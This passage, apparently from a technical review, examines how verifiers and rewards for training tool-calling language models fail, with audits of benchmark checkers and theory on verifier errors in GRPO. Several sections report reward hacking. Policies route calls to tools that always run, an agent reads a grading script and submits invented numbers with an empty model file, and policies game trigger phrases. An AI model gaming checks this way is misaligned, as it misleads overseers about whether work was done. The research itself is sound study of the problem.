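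Kulkarni and colleagues blame the other collapse on the reward penalizing valid alternatives to the stored call, but this can't be the whole explanation. When one call needs the result of another, the two usually have only one possible order, yet the policy already failed about 85% of the questions at depth 2. On BFCL, the same policy correctly made no call on just 0.81% of the requests that no tool fitted. Qian and colleagues' own 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.85% on such requests with the same type of reward, which suggests that the policy was a weak version of the baseline.

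Removing parts of the execution-based reward gave a surprising result:

| Reward | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.15 |
| Format, answer and execution | 63.58 |
| Format, answer and schema | 71.28 |
| All four | 98.57 |

Adding only an execution check to the reward made the policy worse. In the training logs, it sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that nearly always ran, regardless of what the user had asked. For example, a weather tool that accepts any city would nearly always run.

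The increase from 71% to 99% is harder to interpret. In a separate run with the full reward and standard GRPO, the training reward stayed near 0.73 for about 250 steps before rising sharply. If success depends on whether a run makes such a rise, only repeated runs could show that every component is essential.

The gains were smaller on tests that the researchers did not build. The policy scored 68.92% on BFCL, compared with 66.30% for a policy trained with the outcome-only reward and 64.31% before training. On NestFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, it scored 68.4%, compared with 47.6% for the policy trained to match stored calls.

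### The expected answer remains

*TIER* doesn't need a reference path, but half of its points still depend on a stored answer. Rewriting a tool's schema doesn't require new reference calls, but changing the data the tool returns can make the stored answers wrong.

Kulkarni and colleagues needed reference calls again when they trained on ToolACE and xLAM. These datasets store calls but no working tools or outputs, so they built stand-ins that returned the arguments they received. The verifier then checked the output by comparing the required arguments with those in the stored call. Running the stand-ins provided no information about the world beyond what the schema check had already covered.

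### PROVE: live servers and reference calls

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROVE, a more realistic environment with 343 tools across 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a travel agency. The services communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The services keep state, so a transfer lowers an account's balance and a later payment can fail for lack of money.

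The reward is a weighted sum of five parts:

| Part | Largest contribution | What it measures | Uses reference calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.5 | the tool exists, required parameters have suitable types, the call runs | no |
| Coverage | 0.5 | the policy made each reference call, with its parameter names and in a workable order | yes |
| Tool names | 0.2 | the share of calls whose tool appears in the reference | yes |
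| Argument values | 0.1 | the share of values that match the reference | yes |
| Efficiency | 0 | a penalty for calls beyond a budget | yes |

Only validity can be scored without a reference. Even the efficiency penalty uses one, because the call budget is 1.5 times the number of reference calls, rounded up. If the reference has four calls, the policy can make six without a penalty.

The Paris call would earn 1.2 out of 1.3, since it has the right tool and parameter name and runs successfully. If the eight calls in a group differed only in the city, GRPO would still give the right and wrong cities clearly different advantages, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group that also varied in tools or in missing steps, the wrong city would have little effect on a call's advantage.

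The reward also does not depend on the state of the services afterward. If the policy transfers money to the wrong account, the bank records the transfer, but the verifier checks only that the call ran and that an argument differed from the reference.

A language model, Gemma-4-31B, generated requests about accounts and events that existed in the services, then made the calls used as references. Abdelaziz and colleagues replayed each conversation on freshly reset services and discarded it if more than 30% of the calls caused errors. This shows that most of the reference calls run, but not that they did what the request asked.

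The table shows results before and after training on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user.

| Model | BFCL, several turns | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 → 29.0 | 25.0 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 26.9 | 25.8 → 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 → 16.8 | 15.0 → 21.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 → 33.5 | 24.9 → 31.3 |

The gains on τ²-bench are consistent across models, while the large gain on BFCL comes from one model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered the τ²-bench scores of three of the four models, so the reward, and not only the data, contributed to the gains.

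It's less clear which part of the reward helped. Without the validity part, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell from 29.0% to 23.8%, but its τ²-bench score rose from 28.6% to 30.7%. Without the tool-name part, its BFCL score fell to 23.0%. But the BFCL score also fell to 22.6% with the full reward when a different model generated the data, and Abdelaziz and colleagues describe that change as within noise. The losses from removing single parts could therefore be noise too.

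### Testing the verifier before training

A verifier that inspects the database after a booking can test for the wrong condition. Suppose it checks for a seat on the March 3 flight to Oslo in the user's name. If that booking was already in the database at the start, a policy that does nothing receives the reward. No policy can receive it if the condition depends on a field that the booking tool never fills in.

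Developers can catch both faults before training by running the verifier on two states. In the notation of *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, the verifier $R$ must satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state before the policy acts and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the state after a known solution. Other projects use similar tests. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) evaluates each target condition on the starting state and replaces or revises any that already hold.

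A verifier can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose the user wants two seats to Oslo, and the known solution makes one booking for two people. The table compares two bad verifiers.

| State after the calls | Right verdict | Accepts any new booking | Requires a database identical to the known solution's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | reject | reject | reject |
| One booking for two people | accept | accept | accept |
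| One booking for one person | reject | **accept** | reject |
| Two bookings for one person each | accept | accept | **reject** |

Both verifiers satisfy the rule, because it covers only the first two rows. *UI-Mate* therefore adds tests like the last two, which require the verifier to reject a plausible but wrong result and accept a different valid one. The extra tests are worthwhile because a language model audited verifiers that had passed the basic rule and judged about 18% of them inconsistent with their instructions.

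*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) applies a related test to each stage of a long task. A stage's checks must fail both on the state before the stage begins and when its key step is missing. Every file path, port or account that a check relies on must appear in the instruction. This prevents false negatives like those in Countdown when the prompt doesn't make clear that the policy must use every number.

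*CrossEnv* (2026) also uses attempts by an agent, keeping a task only if replaying the reference actions passes and at least two of five independent attempts succeed. The successful attempts show that an agent can find an acceptable solution from the instruction alone, but requiring two of them also filters out hard tasks. A task that the agent solves one time in five has only about a 26% chance of being kept.

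### Where the required state comes from

The known solution in this rule counts as a reference even though the verifier doesn't have to compare the policy's calls with it. *CrossEnv* derives its conditions from the task's objective and from what the tools returned and changed during the reference run. *WEFT* (2026) also writes its checks from a reference run, and it accepts different calls that reach the same results.

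If the conditions are derived from one solution, the verifier may require incidental details of that solution. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *CUA-Gym* by dividing the work between two AI agents. One constructs the starting and solved states. The other writes the reward from the task and those states, without access to the scripts that produced them. The system repeats the process until the reward distinguishes the two states.

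A program can sometimes work out what counts as a correct result. *I-PTC* (2026) stores the full starting state of its simulated services and recalculates the expected answer from it. Checking a question about the highest-rated restaurant therefore requires a rule for finding the highest rating, but not a stored restaurant name. This resembles Countdown, except that someone must write a rule for each kind of question. *Veritas* (2026) goes further and has a program generate the verifier from the task statement and starting state, without a solution or labels.

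Even a correct condition on the final state can miss damage done along the way. A policy could cancel the user's hotel reservation and then make an identical one, leaving the database as required but costing the user a cancellation fee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state.

### The price of trying things out

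GRPO needs several attempts at each request. On a real airline's website, eight successful booking attempts would buy eight sets of tickets. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about payments, saying that nobody would make several in the hope that one was right.

PROVE's settings of 16 requests per step, 16 attempts per request and 350 steps work out to about 90,000 attempts per model, many with several calls. Real services limit how often a client can call them, and some charge for each call. Kulkarni and colleagues note that their method assumes execution is cheap, repeatable and safe.

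The attempts can also interfere with one another. If they share one database and the first takes the last seat on a flight, the other seven fail even if their calls are correct. PROVE gives each attempt its own copy of the state, and the services can be reset. Wang and colleagues built 94 imitation web applications because they could not reset real websites or control their contents. The imitations leave out rate limits, network delays and rare server failures, so a policy gets no practice handling them.

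Another option is to record real responses and replay them. Cheng and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 responses from Booking.com's tools, which made training fast and repeatable. But if the policy makes a call that wasn't recorded, the environment returns an error such as "No results found", so the call counts as a failure even if it was correct. Recordings also can't show how one action changes the result of the next.

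Guo and colleagues reduce the number of real calls by having the model write several candidates, predict what each would do and whether it will succeed, and submit only the most promising. On BFCL, overall success rose from 84.3% with one candidate to 88.4% with 64. The model learned to make these predictions from records of earlier calls and from further calls during reinforcement learning, so the method avoids repeated execution only after training.

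## How often function-call checkers are wrong

Many of the accuracy figures for function calling come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), an open-source benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its first two versions test single requests. The third added multi-turn conversations, and the fourth added tasks such as web search. Every score depends on a program that decides whether a call is right. Two audits from 2026 tested such programs. One compared BFCL's checker with a repaired version, and the other had experts review the official verdicts.

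For single requests, BFCL uses abstract syntax tree (AST) matching. The checker parses the call without running it, then compares the tool, parameter names, types and values with an answer key. The key lists the acceptable values for each parameter, so for a weather request it could include both "Palo Alto" and "Palo Alto, CA". If any value isn't on its list, the checker marks the whole answer wrong.

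### The same outputs under two checkers

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to produce the correct function call. To train it, the team had to find out which of eight models could answer each of about 99,000 requests. They couldn't run most of the calls because the requests involve thousands of different tools, many of them private. Instead, they tried BFCL's checker, found that it worked badly on other datasets, and repaired it.

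The table shows both checkers' verdicts on the same outputs from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat. The last two columns count the answers on which the checkers disagreed.

| Dataset | Answers | Correct by BFCL's checker | Correct by repaired checker | Only the repaired checker accepts | Only BFCL's checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single requests | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
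| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |

If the repaired checker were always right, BFCL's checker would have rejected about 80% of the correct answers on xLAM, the APIGen dataset that Bensal and colleagues used, but only 3% of those on BFCL's own requests. It would have accepted about 3% of the wrong answers on xLAM and 2% on BFCL's requests.

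### Five causes

Agarwal and colleagues traced the wrong rejections to five causes. The last column shows whether a plain equality test on the parsed values would also reject the answer.

| Cause | Model's answer | Stored answer | Plain equality also fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List order | `["haunted house", "mystery"]` | `["mystery", "haunted house"]` | yes |
| Omitted default | `limit=50` | `limit=50, page=0` | yes |
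| Text formatting | `"15 June"` | `"15th June"` | yes |
| Nested object | login details for two services | identical | no |
| Ambiguous list | `[[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]]` | identical | no |

In the list-order example, the values are keywords for a book search, so their order doesn't matter. But the repaired checker ignores the order of every simple list, so it would also accept a latitude and longitude in the wrong order if a tool takes them as a list.

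In the second example, the tool's description gives 0 as the default for `page`, so both calls request the same thing. The repaired checker reads the default from the description and accepts the omission if that default equals the stored value. In the earlier weather example, it would accept a call without `units` only if the description gave Celsius as the default.

The repaired checker standardizes capital letters, spaces, punctuation and timestamps in text. It treats `1990-05-15T00:00:00` and `1990-05-15T00:00:00Z` as equal, although the `Z` marks universal time and the standard reading without it is local time. The difference doesn't matter for the date of birth in the paper's example, but it could move a meeting by several hours.

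BFCL's checker marks every answer involving a nested object wrong, even if the answer is correct. A nested object is a value with named parts of its own, such as a username and password for each service. The checker looks up every type in a table that has no entry for `object`, the standard name for this type in tool schemas, so the lookup fails with an error.

The ambiguous lists come from how BFCL stores its answers. The answer key puts acceptable values in a list, so a single value made of three lists looks the same as three alternative values. The checker therefore accepts only an answer that equals one of the three lists, and it rejects an exact copy of the stored answer. The repaired checker uses the schema to tell the two cases apart.

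The nested-object and ambiguous-list errors come from misreading data from other sources, and stricter or looser matching would not change them. This limits what the score of 17.35% shows about training rewards. Bensal and colleagues required an exact match on the same dataset, and the much older Qwen2-72B still scored 73.7% on the first try. The other three causes can also cause errors in exact-match rewards, unless the training software standardizes the values before comparing them.

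### The repaired checker can be wrong too

If two texts still differ after standardization, and the stored one has more than one word, the repaired checker measures their similarity. DistilBERT, a small language model, converts each text into a list of numbers, and the checker accepts the answer if the cosine similarity of the two lists is at least 0.85 (identical lists score 1). Similar texts can still request different things. "Cancel the morning flight" and "cancel the evening flight" differ by one word, so the checker may accept one in place of the other.

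The rule can also reject correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues give "IL" and "Illinois" as equally correct values, but the similarity test doesn't apply when the stored value is a single word. By the rules they describe, "IL" would fail unless the answer key listed "IL" too.

They validated the repaired checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and verdicts from a language model. But they reject language-model judges as a source of labels elsewhere in the paper, because the judges often accepted calls with subtly wrong values. The disagreement counts are therefore good evidence that BFCL's checker has large faults on data from outside BFCL, but they don't measure its error rate exactly.

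No checker can correct a wrong reference. In ConFETTI, a set of conversations written by people, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of the 506 stored answers (14%). One stored answer used the checking account number when the user had asked about a savings account. Another converted an appointment at 4:20 p.m. Eastern time to 09:20 universal time instead of 20:20. The team also clarified 86 conversations, nearly all because the stored call contained a year the user had never mentioned. GPT-5 flagged the suspect answers for a person to review, so any errors it missed are probably still there.

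### Experts against the official verdicts

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with human judgment. Three experts read the full record of each task, including the request, calls, tool outputs and changes to the environment. They spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, about 11 minutes per task.

| Benchmark | Source of the official verdict | Tasks reviewed | Experts disagreed |
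|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | database comparison and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL, version 4 | AST matching and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | language model | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | language model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Language-model judges can be unreliable too. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings, the model's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that variation came from the agent making different calls, and some came from the judge writing new criteria for each task in every run.

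These percentages are shares of all verdicts, not false-positive or false-negative rates. On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were false negatives and three were false positives. Only a failed task can produce a false positive, so the false-positive rate is three divided by the number of real failures, not by all 112 verdicts. The agent, Kimi-K2.6, passed 78% of the retail tasks in a separate test by some of the same researchers. If it passed about as many here, the experts would have counted roughly 20 real failures, and the verifier would have passed about 15% of them.

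The paper doesn't divide the 40 BFCL disagreements into the two kinds, but it does examine 50 conversations, 25 of which officially failed. In 20 of those failures, the final state of the simulated tools differed from the expected one. Some agents had left out a required action. Others had done what the user asked, but with different punctuation or a difference in a detail unrelated to the request.

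### How much the reviewers changed

Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) show in *Forethought* how much such a review can change BFCL scores. They tested Forethought, their own system for planning and checking tool calls, with several language models. Experts reviewed the official failures and overturned those they considered scoring errors. The last column is calculated from the two scores.

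| System | Official score | Score after review | Share of failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 85.5 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought | 73.0 | 91.5 | 69% |

With Forethought, Haiku trailed Opus on the official score but led it after the review. This may be because Forethought makes more preparatory calls than the reference answers contain. For example, when a user asked for a flight from Los Angeles to New York, the system looked up both airport codes and logged in before booking, while the reference answer used the codes directly and skipped the login.

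Another possible reason is bias, since the reviewers were judging a system from the company behind the study. Bhat and colleagues do not claim that the reviewers were independent of the system's development, and they note that nobody has independently audited the corrected labels. They treat the official scores as their main result. The two papers share several authors and report the same number of reviewers and hours, so they are probably not independent evidence.

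Some of the corrections are also debatable. Agarwal and colleagues, who reused BFCL's simulated conversations, say the scoring compares the final state and requires every result of the reference calls to appear among the model's results. In one case that the reviewers overturned, the agent moved into a folder and searched it, while the reference searched the folder from outside. Both searches found the same files, but the agent ended up in a different folder, which would matter if the user's next request referred to the current folder.

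Zhu and colleagues found a lower error rate on a different kind of task, where agents operate websites or computers. They judged 15.3% of 150 sampled fail verdicts from five benchmarks to be wrong, according to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026). They didn't review any passes, so their audit could not find false positives.

### A wrong total and a reward for doing nothing

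Vaghasiya and colleagues describe one τ²-bench error in each direction. In the false negative, a user canceled two reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. But the verifier also searched the reply for the text "1628", a total that included the canceled flights, and failed the agent because the text wasn't there. (The paper lists this case under retail, although it concerns flights.)

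The error came from the stored number, so a better text comparison would not have fixed it. An agent that gave the wrong total of 1628 would have passed this part of the check.

In the false positive, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, which left the database unchanged. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged and no other check required a return.

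The test described earlier, which requires a verifier to reject the starting state, would have flagged this task. But developers can't apply it to every task, because sometimes the agent should change nothing, for instance when a store's policy forbids a return. In those cases, a database comparison can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that never tried, so the verifier also has to check what the agent looked up or told the user.

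### Checking the state before asking a judge

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, to reduce both kinds of error. For each task, a program first tests specific conditions, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains the new event. The program ignores the rest of the environment, so an unrelated difference doesn't cause the agent to fail. A language model then judges only what the program can't test, such as whether the reply is clear, and it can't overrule a failed condition.

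The verdicts agreed with the experts' in 401 (95.5%) of 420 cases, which covered 70 tasks and six models. All 19 disagreements were false negatives. The language-model judge had little influence on these results, since it rejected only two of the 348 cases in which the agents met the programmed conditions.

The verifier had no false positives, but the experts counted only 55 failures, 29 of them by the small Llama-3.1-8B, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. The tasks also differ from those in the other benchmarks. The verifier's designers ran the comparison themselves and acknowledge that it isn't a controlled test. The comparison supports checking specific conditions first, but doesn't show that this method would reach 95.5% agreement on BFCL or τ²-bench.

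### When the agent looks for a shortcut

The experts reviewed agents that were mostly trying to complete their tasks, but a grader can also fail because an agent looks for a way around it. Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates of 0% to 22.3% across 13 models for graders that use scripts to check tool-using agents, based on Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, described earlier. The 22.3% rate comes from the harder versions of the benchmark's tasks, which had more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. The lowest rate on those versions was 1.2%.

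An exploit rate is the share of runs in which the model took a prohibited shortcut, whether or not its answer was right, so it reflects the model's behavior as well as the grader's weakness. The benchmark checks correctness separately by recomputing the results where the agent has no access. Its tasks use files, a command line and Python, so the rates don't directly apply to requests such as booking a flight.

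One exploit resembles a weakness of schema checks, because the output had the right form, like the Paris weather call. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy, but a script checked only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. The agent read the script, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives counts for newer models. Among the passing runs it assessed, it labeled 1 of 22 as gamed for Opus, 3 of 15 for Sonnet and 10 of 21 for GPT-Sol. GPT-Sol had 49 gamed runs in total, most of which did not fully pass. For a training reward, the share of passing runs that were gamed is more useful than the total, because it shows how much of the reward would go to gaming.

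### From benchmark errors to training errors

The audits examined finished models on fixed sets of tasks. In training, the policy keeps changing, so the outputs the verifier checks can change within hours. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. They suspect that fixed tests understate how often a policy will find verifier errors it can exploit, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

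The causes of a checker's errors are more likely than its measured error rates to stay the same during training. A checker that crashes on nested objects will crash on every training request that contains one, and a wrong stored total will stay wrong however the policy changes. But the number of calls rejected for omitting default values depends on how the policy writes calls. If the policy learns to write `page=0` every time, the measured false-negative rate falls, even though its calls are no more useful than before.

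Repeated sampling during training also turns up verifier errors that an audit is likely to miss. Suppose one in every 50 of a policy's attempts at a task is a wrong call that the verifier accepts. An audit that samples one attempt has a 2% chance of including such a call, while a GRPO group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including at least one. Each later pass over the same task adds another chance for the error to occur.

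To measure a checker's error rates in a particular run, a developer has to sample responses from several stages of that run and have people judge both the accepted and the rejected ones. The accepted responses are easy to neglect because nothing appears to have gone wrong, but all false positives, like the unreturned orders, are among them.

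## What a checker's mistakes do to training

The simplest account of how verifier errors affect training assumes that they are random. Every wrong response has the same chance $a$ of earning the reward, and every correct one has the same chance $b$ of missing it, whatever the response contains. A correct response then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap between them is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

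Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 35% of correct ones gives an average reward of 0.65 to correct answers and 0.05 to wrong ones, so $J$, their difference, is 0.60.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO should behave for different values of $J$. If $J$ is positive, correct answers earn more than wrong ones and gradually replace them, and if $J$ is negative, the reverse happens. If $J$ is 0, as when a coin toss decides every reward, accuracy drifts in no particular direction. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with random errors added to the rewards, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as $J$ dropped below 0.

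### What normalization adds

Suppose the policy is right with probability $p$. The average reward is then $m = a + Jp$. GRPO subtracts this average, which removes the constant $a$, and divides by the standard deviation. The average advantage of a correct response therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

The table gives this difference for a perfect verifier and for two verifiers that both have a $J$ of 0.60.

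| Verifier | Policy is right 25% of the time | Policy is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| $a$ = 0.05, $b$ = 0.35 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| $a$ = 0.35, $b$ = 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

False positives weaken the signal more while the policy is mostly wrong, and false negatives weaken it more once the policy is mostly right. This may explain why two studies disagree about which error is worse. False positives did more harm in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, where even error-free training reached only 20.8%. At a $J$ of 0.3, training reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the easier GSM8K problems and found false negatives more damaging, according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi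 and colleagues, 2026).

### Slower, or worse?

In Rad and colleagues' theory, any positive $J$ eventually leads to full accuracy on every prompt that the policy sometimes gets right. Errors affect only how long this takes, but the effect can be large. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, where t is the training time, but only 1/t if there are any false negatives. Reducing the remaining mistakes to a hundredth then requires 100 times the training time, compared with ten times for a perfect verifier.

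The standard deviation causes the slowdown. When nearly every response in a group succeeds, a rare failure gets a large negative advantage, like the −2.65 in the earlier example with seven successes. If the verifier also rejects correct responses at random, failures are no longer rare, and a real mistake gets a less negative advantage.

Actual training runs end long before the theory's limit. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with random errors and tried to make up for them by sampling more responses per prompt, but an accuracy gap remained.

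The penalty for drifting from a saved copy of the policy can also lower the final accuracy, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved for an idealized version of the algorithm. In their formula, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

$$e^{J/(\beta\sigma)}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards once accuracy has settled. Suppose the policy starts at 25% and $\beta$ is 1. With a perfect verifier, accuracy settles at about 81%. With $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.35, it settles at about 54%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, however, both end above 99.9%, so the theorem matters in practice only when the penalty is strong.

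Experiments with random errors give mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite one that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, giving an average $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It reached 75.9% without reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

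### Errors that depend on the response

Most real checkers make *systematic* errors, which occur under specific conditions rather than at random. The Countdown checkers accept `//` whenever it appears, and Xin's cascade accepts an answer that is off by one only if the reference is at least 10,000. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such errors, so $a$ and $b$ change during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by adding each to an exact verifier. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows their accuracy on 500 new sums.

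| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use the LaTeX marker `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
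| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false positives did far more harm than random errors, which mostly delayed learning. However, OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier randomly rejected half of the model's correct answers.

With "Certainly", the policy began its response with the word and then usually reasoned correctly. But it earned the reward whether or not the sum was right, so the reward gave it little incentive to improve. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. One response gave −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

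The initial error rate did not predict this collapse. At the start of training, the "python" rule produced very few false positives, so $J$ was close to 1. Conversely, a verifier that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, so $J$ was close to 0, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo learned to repeat certain English words, which caused the language detector to make mistakes.

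A verifier that makes fewer errors can even do more damage. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepts near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the correct answer, either slightly too high or slightly too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policy trained with it did worse, probably because the reward now pushed its answers in one direction.

### Can the policy find the trigger?

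To find out which triggers cause a collapse, the researchers did 51 more training runs with OLMo, each time accepting any response that contained a particular short phrase. They measured how often the untrained model used each phrase and the phrase's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage an exact verifier would give to responses containing it. The conditional advantage is negative when responses with the phrase are wrong more often than usual.

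| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers. The more common one ruined the policy, which ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the sums. The rarer one did almost no harm, because the policy learned to solve the sums without using the phrase.

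The same flaw can therefore ruin training for one model and do no harm to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. The same happened with most models in Countdown-Code, which never tried to edit the test.

The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. When it earned the reward 50% of the time, the policy stopped using it. A likely reason is that once a policy can solve more than half of its sums, it earns more by trying to solve them than by using the trigger.

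Egashira and colleagues used invented verifier errors, so their results don't show how often real verifiers have triggers this easy to find. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied false positives in an existing set of programming tests. They report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20 points, and that the errors didn't become more common over 800 steps. In another study they cite, a language-model judge accepted stock openings, and 94% of the outputs from the policy trained against it became the words "Thought Process:".

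Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of tool-using agents. The closest evidence in function calling is the run described earlier, in which the policy sent most questions to a few tools that nearly always worked, a way of triggering the reward that any policy can find.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

A developer normally sees only the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when the reward can rise while the policy gets worse. Their analysis assumes the verifier never rejects a correct response. They call wrong responses that the verifier accepts hacks. Let $u$ be the share of responses the verifier accepts, and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then $u(1-h)$.

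Suppose $u$ rises from 50% to 60% while $h$ rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up by a fifth, but correct responses have fallen from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls whenever

$$u\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss from the shift toward hacks, and the right side is the gain from more acceptances.

Two effects determine whether $h$ grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a change to the policy's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Then

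$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h} = u(1-u)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so each update favors hacks more when they are already more common among the accepted responses. The first term is positive when learning to avoid rejection helps hacks more than it helps correct responses. For example, practice at writing calls that run might help a policy with every tool, but help most with the "safe" ones.

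In a small simulation, the change in correctness depended on the starting value of $h$, the share of accepted responses that were hacks. When $h$ started at 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

### Why the training log can't settle it

Moya and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can reliably detect hacks from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward and update. Two cases can have the same verifier, with every accepted response correct in the first and some wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same record. An algorithm that flags hacks in the second case must therefore raise false alarms just as often in the first.

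The proof applies only to algorithms that get all their information about correctness from the verifier's verdicts. A person who reads the log of a Countdown-Code run can see that the policy changed the target, because they know the original puzzle, which the record does not include.

In an *audit*, as the researchers call this kind of check, someone or something establishes whether an accepted response is really correct. Their method uses audits to find the parameter change that would make the known hacks less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate grows, and adds the rest to the normal update. Because the acceptance rate grows as before, any drop in hacks allows an equal rise in correct responses.

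A test of the method used Qwen2-0.5B and a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted response | – | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of them | – | 95.2% |

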